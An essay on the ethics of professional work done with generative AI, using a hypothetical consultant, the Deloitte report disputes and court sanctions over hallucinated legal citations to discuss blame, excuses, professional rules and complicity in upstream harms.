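# Ethical responsibility for the tools and outputs of professional work, and whether using a harmful tool excuses other lapses

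## What are people responsible for when they work with a tool?

The ethics of professional tools concerns what people are responsible for when they do skilled work with equipment, software or materials that can go wrong, or whose production or supply caused harm. Philosophers discuss these problems in terms of responsibility, excuse, hypocrisy and complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong done mainly by others. Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, is now the most familiar example. Chatbots sometimes invent facts. The companies behind them use a great deal of electricity and water, and trained them on books and articles, often without asking the authors. But the arguments are older than AI and apply equally to a builder's choice of timber or a tailor's choice of cotton.

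### The council report

Suppose a city council hires a consultant to review one of its services. The consultant drafts the report with a chatbot. Two citations in the draft refer to papers that do not exist, and the consultant submits the report without looking them up. The consultant then bills the hours the chatbot saved as hours worked, and does not tell the council about the chatbot.

The case is invented, but parts of it resemble a real one involving Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report for which it had paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars. According to Newsday (2025), the report contained references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. In a revised version, according to Fortune (2025), the firm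 disclosed that it had used a generative AI system and maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations.

A second dispute concerns a NZ$435,000 review for Wellington City Council, in which Deloitte estimated that the council had 330 surplus staff. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists the errors that emerged later. Deloitte had double-counted employees and vacant posts, and had costed everyone at a full-time salary regardless of their hours. The mayor, Andrew Little, said AI had written large parts of the text but did not say which parts. None of the errors obviously came from AI, and people also double-count staff without it. Deloitte stood by the report and said that a human has to sign off its analysis and conclusions. The complaints in both disputes were about errors and AI use, and only the invented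 consultant's case includes a false bill.

That consultant may have to answer for three things. The first is the output, which is whatever a tool produces and a professional then uses, signs or passes on. Here, that is the text of the report, including the invented citations. The second is upstream harm, which people do in making or running the tool. In *Ask an ethicist*, a column for the Australian Ethics Centre, Finlay (2025) answers a worker who is unsure whether to use AI, and names electricity, water, greenhouse gases and the unpaid use of artists' and writers' work. Badly paid labour belongs on the same list. The third is the consultant's lapses, which are breaches of duty separate from the choice of tool. The consultant did not check the citations, padded the bill, and kept quiet about the chatbot when the council would have wanted to know.

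A person can easily fail at one of these responsibilities without failing at the others. If the two papers had existed, the output would have been sound, but the consultant would still have failed to check it. A consultant who checked every reference might still miss a subtle error in a statistic, and the output would then be faulty without any obvious lapse. The electricity use would be about the same in both cases. The bill would be just as false if a quick junior colleague, rather than the tool, had saved the hours.

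### Cause, blame and account

The word "responsible" has several senses, and people arguing about tools tend to switch between them. It can refer to a duty, as when a contract makes a consultant responsible for checking sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* instead discusses whether a person stands in the right relation to an act for others to hold them accountable for it, and it separates this from causal responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it.

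In the council case, the invented citations had several causes: the chatbot, the consultant who sent them, the company that released the software, and perhaps a tight deadline. We cannot work out whom to blame just by listing these causes. Few people think very young children are morally responsible for what they cause.

Blameworthiness is narrower, because it requires that a person has done something wrong or bad and is responsible for it in a way that makes blame fitting. The philosopher Gary Watson also distinguished attributing conduct to a person from holding the person accountable for it. Conduct is attributable to someone when it reflects what they value. Holding someone accountable involves demanding certain conduct and responding adversely when the person fails to comply, which Watson thought raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. The padded bill is attributable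 to the consultant because it reveals something about the consultant's priorities, and a council that demands its money back or complains to a professional body is holding the consultant accountable.

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and other attributionists hold that a person can be held accountable for conduct without meeting any further condition, as long as it is attributable to them in the right way. This matters for carelessness. Suppose the consultant never decided to skip the check, but did not care whether the sources were accurate. Attributionists can blame the consultant for that indifference even if it was never under the consultant's control. Critics reply that this is too close to judging someone negatively and calling it blame.

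Repayment is also separate from blame. Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund, but that does not settle which person, if any, deserved blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains both conditions with an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, even though he pressed it freely.

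The consultant seems to have had control, since nobody forced them to use a chatbot or skip the checks. One might object that the firm would have put the draft through a chatbot anyway, so the consultant had no real alternative. But Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. In his example, Black is ready to make Jones do something, but Jones does it for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Critics doubt that Black could be certain what Jones will do unless something has already determined Jones's choice, which is the point in dispute about free will. Even so, the example gives some reason to doubt that "it would have happened anyway" is enough to clear someone. A different worry about control, called the responsibility gap, is that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does. That worry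 belongs with the question of who answers for errors.

On the usual account, a person meets the knowledge condition if they have some awareness of what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives, although philosophers dispute each of these requirements. The consultant has all four kinds of awareness when preparing the bill. They know they are charging for hours they did not work, that the council will pay for those hours, and that they could have written down the true figure.

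Responsibility for the citations is harder to judge, because the consultant did not know that the papers were invented. How much this excuses the consultant depends on how specifically a person must foresee an outcome to be responsible for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas have held that the person must have believed that exactly this kind of event could result. Others, including John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think a more general belief is enough. On their view, the consultant need only have believed that something in the draft might well be false.

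Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief has to be in the person's mind at the time. Suppose the consultant has read several articles about chatbots inventing references but is not thinking about them on the afternoon of the deadline. Zimmerman requires conscious awareness for blame, so the consultant would have an excuse, at least in principle. Opponents cite the case of a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds it the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could also avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about the risks.

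Ignorance can itself be a fault. Suppose John, who works at a fitness centre, threw away the instruction booklet and ignored a sign above the button. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", one by which people leave themselves ignorant of the wrong they will go on to do. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance, not knowing something one should have found out, is at most a partial excuse. The consultant could have opened the two references in a few minutes. It is much less settled how much a professional should find out about how the tool itself was made.

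### Justifications and excuses

The standard account of how people defend their conduct comes from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), which distinguishes justifications from excuses. A person who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while a person who excuses an act admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility for it, or any. In Austin's example, someone accused of dropping a tea-tray offers a justification by saying that an emotional storm was about to break, and an excuse by saying that there was a wasp.

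Suppose the consultant says the chatbot freed time for interviews with residents, which improved the report. The consultant is trying to justify using the chatbot. Saying "I thought the software checked its own references" is an attempt to excuse the citations. A defence of one act may not cover another, and the interviews do not justify the bill. Austin noticed a similar ambiguity in blame. Blaming someone for a broken vase may mainly mean disapproving of the breaking, or mainly holding that person responsible for it. The person can respond to the disapproval with a justification and to the charge of responsibility with an excuse.

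Few excuses clear anyone completely. Austin says the average excuse gets a person out of the fire and into the frying pan. A consultant who blames a mistake on haste, for example, still admits to having rushed. The boundary between excuses and justifications is not always sharp. Someone who pleads provocation may mean that they were not fully in control of themselves, which is an excuse, or that the other person deserved it, which is a justification. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, a later paper that draws on Austin, observes that both kinds of defence exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that people have found it difficult to agree on how they differ. Austin's version of the distinction is clear enough for the council report.

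The excuses people accept also depend on what is at stake. Austin remarked that people more readily excuse someone for inadvertently treading on a snail than on a baby. He added that they set stricter standards for acts with fixed rules, such as spelling. Citation is similar, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, and anyone with a library catalogue can usually check.

Professionals may bear more responsibility for a tool's mistakes than private users do, partly because those mistakes can do more harm. Someone who passes on a chatbot's invented reference to a friend probably does little harm, but a council that relies on a consultant's report may cut jobs or close services because of it. The consultant also claims expertise that the council lacks, which is why the council is paying and why it may be slow to spot a mistake. And a consultant who signs a report vouches for its contents,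 whoever or whatever drafted it.

### Reasons that other reasons can outweigh

Understanding upstream harm also requires the idea of a pro tanto reason, which, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, "genuinely speaks in favour" of an act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Reasons against an act work the same way. The encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend at a café and on the way sees a child in a burning building. If the only downside to saving the child is breaking the promise, the person must save the child. The promise was still a real reason to go to the café, and the friend can expect an explanation.

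A reason can also fail to arise. A promise made under coercion, for example, may give no reason to keep it, so there is nothing to outweigh. Similarly, if the council had said in the contract that it did not care which software the consultant used, the consultant might have had no duty to mention the chatbot.

According to a standard principle, an option is permissible if and only if no alternative has stronger reasons in its favour. The consultant could have written the report by hand, drafted it with the chatbot and checked it, or drafted it with the chatbot and sent it unchecked. Upstream harm is a reason against using the chatbot, though one that can be outweighed, and the hours saved are a reason in favour. But a consultant who defends the unchecked draft by comparing it only with writing by hand ignores the option of using the chatbot and checking the draft. Some critics find the principle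 too demanding, since it seems to require people to justify everything they buy for themselves against the good the money could have done for the world's poorest people.

Weighing a tool's costs against its benefits also affects blame. Suppose the consultant regards the chatbot's emissions as a real cost but sincerely believes that the benefits outweigh it, and so does not believe that using the chatbot is wrong overall. Philosophers who think people are directly blameworthy only for acts they believe are wrong overall would say that the consultant is not directly blameworthy for using it, even if the weighing was mistaken. Others, such as Elizabeth Harman, think that knowing about the features that make an act wrong, in this case the emissions, can be enough for blame, even if the person concludes that the act is not wrong.

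### Three claims

When the council discovers the invented citations, the consultant might make three separate claims in reply: that the chatbot made up the citations, that the technology is an environmental disaster anyway, and that half the council's own staff use it.

- "The tool did it." The chatbot invented the two citations, and the consultant neither composed them nor knew that they were false. Responsibility for them therefore lies with the software, or with the company that made it.
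- "I am already doing wrong by using it, so the rest hardly matters." Anyone who uses the chatbot already has a part in pollution, badly paid labour and the taking of other people's work. Next to that, an unchecked citation or a padded bill is too small to deserve much attention.
- "You use it too, so you cannot object." The critic at the council uses the same kind of chatbot and contributes to the same harms. People who do that have given up the right to criticise the consultant.

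"The tool did it" is about the output, and it has the form of an excuse in Austin's sense, because the speaker admits that the citations are bad but argues that it is unfair to say the consultant produced them. The claim that the rest hardly matters is about lapses, and its premise is upstream harm. It is hard to classify as a justification or an excuse, because the speaker admits to one wrong in order to shrink another. "You use it too" challenges the critic's standing to blame, which is the right to criticise someone for a wrong, and does not defend the consultant's conduct. Many philosophers think hypocrites lose this standing. A person can lack it even when the target is blameworthy, and an auditor who has never used a chatbot could still make the complaint.

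## Who answers for errors in work produced with AI?

The consultant who tells the council "the tool did it" is making a claim that philosophers have debated for more than twenty years, mostly about robots, weapons and cars. If learning machines can cause harms for which no person deserves blame, known as responsibility gaps, it may be nobody's fault that two false citations reached the council.

### The gap argument

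In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. People are responsible for a result only if they had suitable control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes this control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. Sometimes no one is responsible, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

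Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself, using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. It again falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly coded, and that the vehicle was using data it had collected after landing.

His general argument runs roughly like this:

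1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they lack that control if they cannot predict its behaviour.
2. The programmer of an ordinary program writes each instruction and can inspect and correct it. A neural network instead adjusts a large set of numerical weights in response to examples. Nobody can read what it has learned from the weights, so people have to test it to find out how it behaves.
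3. Some machines go on learning in use, by trial and error. Their designers cannot remove the errors without also stopping the learning.
4. So neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular case.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

Matthias did not expect society to give up these machines, because it wants them for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to change.

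Chatbots fit part of this account. The point about learning in use applies to them less directly, because the model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between updates. But the model is a neural network, and nobody can inspect its weights to see which references it will get wrong. Neither the consultant nor the developer could have predicted that these two papers would turn out not to exist.

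### Choosing and checking

One reply is that the consultant controlled whether to use the chatbot and put its text into the report, and could have looked up the references before sending it. Unlike the Mars vehicle, which drives into the hole by itself, a chatbot's draft doesn't affect the council until somebody submits it.

Matthias considered a version of this reply in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system was meant for places without such an expert, and anyone who had one would not need the machine. But the council did have an expert, because it had hired the consultant. This case therefore lacks the responsibility gap left by an unattended machine, at least for mistakes the consultant could reasonably have found.

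Matthias thought that statistical knowledge did not solve the problem of foresight. Even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, he wrote, a particular lift may still make an error, so the figure does not settle who is responsible when one does. This seems too strict. We blame a driver with worn brakes for a crash even though the driver could not predict at which junction they would fail. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots invent references has reason to check them. Matthias himself allowed that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers, which is also a failure to deal with a risk whose timing nobody can predict.

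The reply is weaker when checking is difficult. Suppose the chatbot also summarised 200 interviews with residents and left out a common complaint. The consultant would have to read the interviews to discover this, so the tool would save very little time. They could instead read a sample of the interviews, or tell the council that nobody had checked the summary. If neither would make the risk acceptable, the mistake was to use the chatbot for that task at all, which was the consultant's decision.

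A subtle error might still get through after a sensible choice of tool and a careful check, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Careful human researchers also make mistakes that are nobody's fault. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that AI makes the moral situation significantly new or worse. Gogoshin gives a more radical reason than the comparison with human error, which is that blame is a flawed practice anyway. On this view, what people really want from blame, such as better behaviour and less harm, does not depend on anyone deserving to suffer for what they did. This will not reassure readers who think that wrongdoers do deserve blame, but it does suggest that the council can get a corrected report and better checks next time without first proving that somebody was blameworthy.

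### Answering without full control

After an error, a client largely wants someone to explain it, correct it and make up for it. A person can be answerable in this way even if they had too little control over the error to be blamed for it. A council that commissioned a report can ask why it cites two papers that do not exist, and "the chatbot produced them and I didn't look them up" is an answer, though a poor one. *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, draft guidance from the Government Digital Service, makes UK government staff responsible for any content or decisions they produce with AI and tells them to be ready to explain those decisions. It has no exception for content they could not have foreseen.

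The philosopher Elinor Mason, whose work Gogoshin discusses, argues that people can become responsible for some acts they did not fully control by taking responsibility for them. Mason has in mind cases such as unconscious bias in personal relationships. Someone who has hurt a friend through such bias, and who values the friendship, has a reason to take responsibility instead of saying they could not help it, though Mason does not consider this a duty. Professionals differ because they take responsibility before anything has gone wrong, and clients pay them partly for doing so.

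### What a signature does

Richard Moran and other philosophers have defended the assurance view of testimony, on which a speaker who tells someone something offers to answer for its truth, in addition to supplying evidence. Signing a report makes that offer explicit, and the council relies on the consultant to have taken the care normal in the profession.

A professional's signature vouches for what the reader can reasonably expect, not for the truth of every sentence. Auditors who sign a company's accounts have tested only samples, and people who use accounts know this. A reader who sees a paper in a list of sources can expect at least that it exists and that somebody has looked at it.

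Delegating this duty does not transfer it. Suppose Ana promises to collect a friend from the airport and asks her brother to go instead. She keeps her promise if he goes but breaks it if he forgets, even though he is also at fault. She may deserve little blame if he is normally reliable, but she still owes her friend an apology and probably the taxi fare. Similarly, a consultant can meet the duty to the council by having a junior colleague check the references. If the junior doesn't check them properly, the consultant has failed the council, which had no agreement with the junior.

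Delegating to a chatbot is usually a worse excuse for an error than delegating to a colleague. A junior who says "I've checked these" gives the consultant some reason to believe it, because the junior knows whether it is true and has a job to lose. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without having checked anything. People accept a calculator's sums without redoing them, though it has nothing to lose either, because calculators have been almost perfectly reliable for decades. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that specialist legal research tools produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools retrieve documents before answering. Newer tools may well do better, but a lawyer would need evidence of a far lower rate before relying on their citations without checking them.

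### Moral crumple zones

This puts a heavy burden on the person who signs. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains how such a burden can become unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

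One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, and had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe that played a part in the accident.

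Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. US aviation rules similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying computers do.

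Some office workers are in a similar position. Elish cites research showing that people become less attentive as automation increases and lose skills they no longer practise. Reading one fluent draft after another to find a rare mistake is the kind of monitoring people do badly. An employee asked to approve fifty machine-written reports a day will do little real checking, but the firm can still blame that employee for the errors.

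The consultant has a much weaker case than the pilots or the plant operators. The pilots had about four minutes, with alarms sounding, and the operators lacked the information they needed. The consultant had access to a library catalogue and, as far as we know, enough time to use it. Elish's argument gives us a reason to examine what an operator could have done before we blame them, and the consultant could have done quite a lot.

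### When blame moves to an employer or a vendor

Suppose the consultant had warned that the draft needed checking, but the firm then set a deadline that left no time for it. The firm would, in effect, have decided to send out unchecked work, and most of the blame would belong to the managers who made that decision. The consultant might still deserve some blame, because they could have said in the report that nobody had verified the references, unless the firm forbade it. If the consultant would otherwise have lost their job, most people would blame them only a little. But a manager's serious fault does not automatically reduce an employee's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

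The conduct rules for American lawyers are similar. A junior lawyer who acts on a supervisor's orders still has to follow the rules, except where the supervisor has given a reasonable answer to an arguable question. That exception doesn't cover citing a case that doesn't exist, because whether a case exists is not arguable.

An employer can also meet its responsibilities and still have a careless employee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief that attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks and filed a corrected version that still misdescribed the cases. His firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 people, and the judge did not penalise it. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally. That seems fair, because he had the training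 and authority to do the work properly, and then a second chance to do it. The firm would have had little defence if it had left its policy unenforced and given staff impossible workloads.

Self-employed professionals have no employer to share the blame. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, complains that official guidance assumes resources that most law practices lack. A large firm can form a committee to assess vendors, keep training records and write a policy, while a lawyer working alone has to do all of it. This is a good reason to excuse some gaps in the paperwork, but not to excuse citing an invented case, since looking up a case takes about as long in a small office as in a large one.

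Blame moves to the vendor when it hides a defect that the user could not reasonably have found. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine of the 1980s whose operators largely escaped blame. If a technician quickly entered a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician would deliver another. Six known accidents involved massive overdoses. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was that patients said they felt pain. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer faced lawsuits.

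A vendor that advertises a research tool as free of invented citations, knowing that it is not, also bears at least some of the blame for the resulting errors. A lawyer who believed such a promise when these tools were new had a partial excuse, but that excuse has become harder to accept as evidence about the tools has spread. Makers of general chatbots commonly warn users that answers may be wrong. A company that could easily have prevented the errors is not excused by its warning, but the warning makes it hard for a professional to claim surprise. Even when the vendor deserves all of the blame, the professional still has to tell the client and correct the work, and can pursue the vendor afterwards.

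### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) by applying existing conduct rules instead of creating new ones. The opinion is advisory but remains the main reference point. The Alabama State Bar relied on it in a 2026 opinion, stating that AI does not create new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work.

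Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every contract in a much larger set. Court filings require more care. Lawyers must review the citations and analysis in them and correct any false statement of law they have already made to the court. These duties follow from candour, the obligation not to mislead a court, and apply whether the mistake came from software or a colleague.

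Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they actually spend, including time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its output. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information and an hour reviewing the draft may charge for an hour and a quarter, even if writing it by hand would have taken five hours. A lawyer on a fixed fee may also have to charge less if the tool has made the work much quicker. State bars have continued in the same direction. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) reports that guidelines adopted in New York on 31 October 2026 allow lawyers to bill for checking AI but not for the time it saved. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* describes an Alabama opinion that cautions lawyers to be open with clients about using AI so that they do not inflate their bills. The council's consultant would fail under any of these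 rules.

Newer guidance also covers AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include separate guidelines on systems with authority to act, on supervising vendors and automated systems, and on the responsibilities of subordinate lawyers. California's bar updated its guidance in May 2026 and, according to NetForLawyers, emphasised that lawyers cannot delegate legal judgment even to an autonomous system and must manually review any filing it generates. This makes a rule of the point in Matthias's footnote that an expert has to check the work when one is available. Manual review also takes up some of the time that an agent could save.

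Some people think the old rules are not enough. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee wants the ABA to add provisions on AI to its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the template for most states' rules.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many countries use as the basis for their own, adopted changes on the use of technology in 2023 that took effect in December 2024. Under the code, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must first determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. An accountant can therefore break the rule by relying on an unsuitable tool, even if the figures are right. Relevant considerations include whether anyone has properly tested the technology and whether the accountant can understand its output in context. The code also warns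 about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when there are reasons to doubt it.

Journals have treated the same problem as a question of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for the material it produced. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in many fields, took the same position in 2023.

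Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, wrote in an editorial that authors must take responsibility for their assertions, their arguments and the sources they do or do not acknowledge, not just for using AI. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reproduces part of the editorial. Portmore presented these guidelines as his own opinion, not yet as the journal's policy.

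Portmore's proposals on disclosure were more controversial. He wanted authors to put any text they borrowed from an AI in quotation marks, and to acknowledge even an AI edit for clarity. In the comments, the philosopher Brian Weatherson objected that nobody expects a graduate student to put quotation marks around a phrase that an adviser suggested. Another reader replied that having a chatbot write a large passage is more like quoting a text than getting advice. Both seem right about their own examples, but a wide range of cases falls between them. An author who doesn't disclose an AI edit may or may not have misled anyone, but either way has a duty to check the work and is responsible for any false citation in it.

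### What courts have done

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, was one of the first cases of this kind. A passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for the research, and it supplied several court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking it. In their defence, Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases, and LoDuca said he had trusted a colleague of many years. The judge, Kevin Castel, wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

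The court did not excuse LoDuca for relying on a colleague or Schwartz for relying on an AI tool. It held heavily against both that they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. Judge Castel indicated that he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the problem at once.

Schwartz's excuse was at least believable in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Judges are now less patient. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes one who wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". The judge considered the lawyer culpable for his ignorance because he should have known the risks by then. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI-assisted legal practice, but granted part of his motion.

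Other penalties have been heavier. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer faced $31,150 in costs payable to the profession's regulator. An expert called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts found inaccurate and fictitious citations in three of a California lawyer's filings, barred him from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A lawyer's attitude seems to matter too. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a lawyer was fined and referred to the state bar after a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in his filings.

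The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions. It listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026). The list therefore grew by almost three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day after that. These totals do not measure how often lawyers make such mistakes. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents looking harder for errors.

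In 2025 Deloitte agreed, without a court's involvement, to repay the Australian government the final instalment of its fee for a report. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed false references in it and alerted the press. Deloitte said the corrections did not change the findings, which may be true. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers with invented citations in their briefs also sometimes win, because they were right on the merits. But false sources do damage even when the conclusion is correct. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, wrote in a January 2026 ruling that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. Similarly, because the report contained an invented quotation from a judge, the department could not rely on the other references until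 somebody had checked them, which it had already paid Deloitte to do.

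## When does using a tool make someone complicit in the harm behind it?

A consultant who checks every citation and bills honestly may still use a chatbot whose makers took books without permission or underpaid the people who labelled its data. Whether the consultant shares responsibility for those acts depends on what complicity requires, which philosophers disagree about.

### Taking part

Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) opens with people connected to harms they did not set out to cause. One buys a table made of wood from a destroyed rainforest, and another helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Kutz thinks that when many people act together, we can't rely on the usual assumption that people are responsible only for what they control and for the difference they make. So many aircrews bombed Dresden in February 1945 that probably no single crew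 changed the number of deaths, and on the usual assumption no crew would be responsible for any of them. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a post on the philosopher Peter Levine's website, calls anyone who shrugged off the deaths for that reason morally defective.

Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people who intentionally participate in a wrong that others commit, or a harm that others cause, are accountable for what the group does, however little difference they made. To participate intentionally, a person must intend to do their part in something the group does together, but need not want the harm, so a navigator on a bombing raid participates intentionally even if they hope the bombs will miss.

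The principle clearly covers the engineers who collected a chatbot's training data, even an engineer whose files the company never used. It is much harder to apply to the consultant, who wants a draft report and does not intend to take part in the company's work. Using a company's product does not make someone part of the company. Some users come closer, for instance by letting the company train on their conversations, but they are not helping with the part of the project that involved taking the books.

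*Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) widens the principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame, again whether or not the person helps cause the harm. A user who has read about the taking of books might then be complicit, depending on what counts as participating. If buying a product is enough, almost everyone who buys electronics or chocolate knowing about the abuses behind them takes part in serious wrongs, and it is hard to explain why the owner of an abusive mine is in a different position from someone with a phone.

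### Making a difference through other people

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that people are complicit only if they make a difference. On this account, the main wrongdoer and the accomplice both affect the world, but the accomplice does so through the main wrongdoer. For example, someone who pays a hitman is responsible for causing the death, although the hitman does the killing.

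Help that turns out to be unnecessary is a problem for this view. Suppose a burglar breaks in with a borrowed crowbar but could have broken in without it. Gardner counts the lender as a contributor, because the crowbar did help. If the crowbar had stayed in the burglar's bag, the lender would only have tried to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity.

Gardner compares such cases with an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer may be right that just as many weapons would have been sold without him. But he has to answer for his own sales, and he can use his rivals' sales to justify them only if he sold weapons in order to keep those rivals out, rather than to make money.

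A subscriber to a chatbot cannot have contributed to training that finished before they subscribed. Their fee may help pay for the next model, though, and if the company keeps taking work without permission, the subscriber may have helped it do so. On Gardner's view, the subscriber cannot defend themselves by pointing out that the company has plenty of other customers. But his argument assumes that the help was real, and it is doubtful that one monthly fee helps a company with hundreds of millions of users do anything it would not have done anyway. Gardner acknowledges that very small contributions to the acts of a large group may raise special difficulties.

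### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they define it as a contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be made knowingly and be at least potentially causal, but the contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aims or join in the wrong.

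Four things determine how much blame the contributor deserves: the badness of the main wrong (B), the contributor's responsibility for the contributing act (R), the size of the contribution (C), and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of online notes on the book, gives the formula as:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that the act could contribute to what someone else was doing and that what the other person was doing was wrong. If any of these conditions fails, R is zero and the person is not to blame. A bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy.

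The consultant does not share the aim of using books without paying for them, so S is zero and so is the second half of the formula. That leaves R × B × C, and C is very small. R falls if an employer insists that staff use the chatbot. C rises if a law firm buys 5,000 subscriptions. It also rises with habitual use, because the authors' summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), lists frequency among the things that make a contribution larger.

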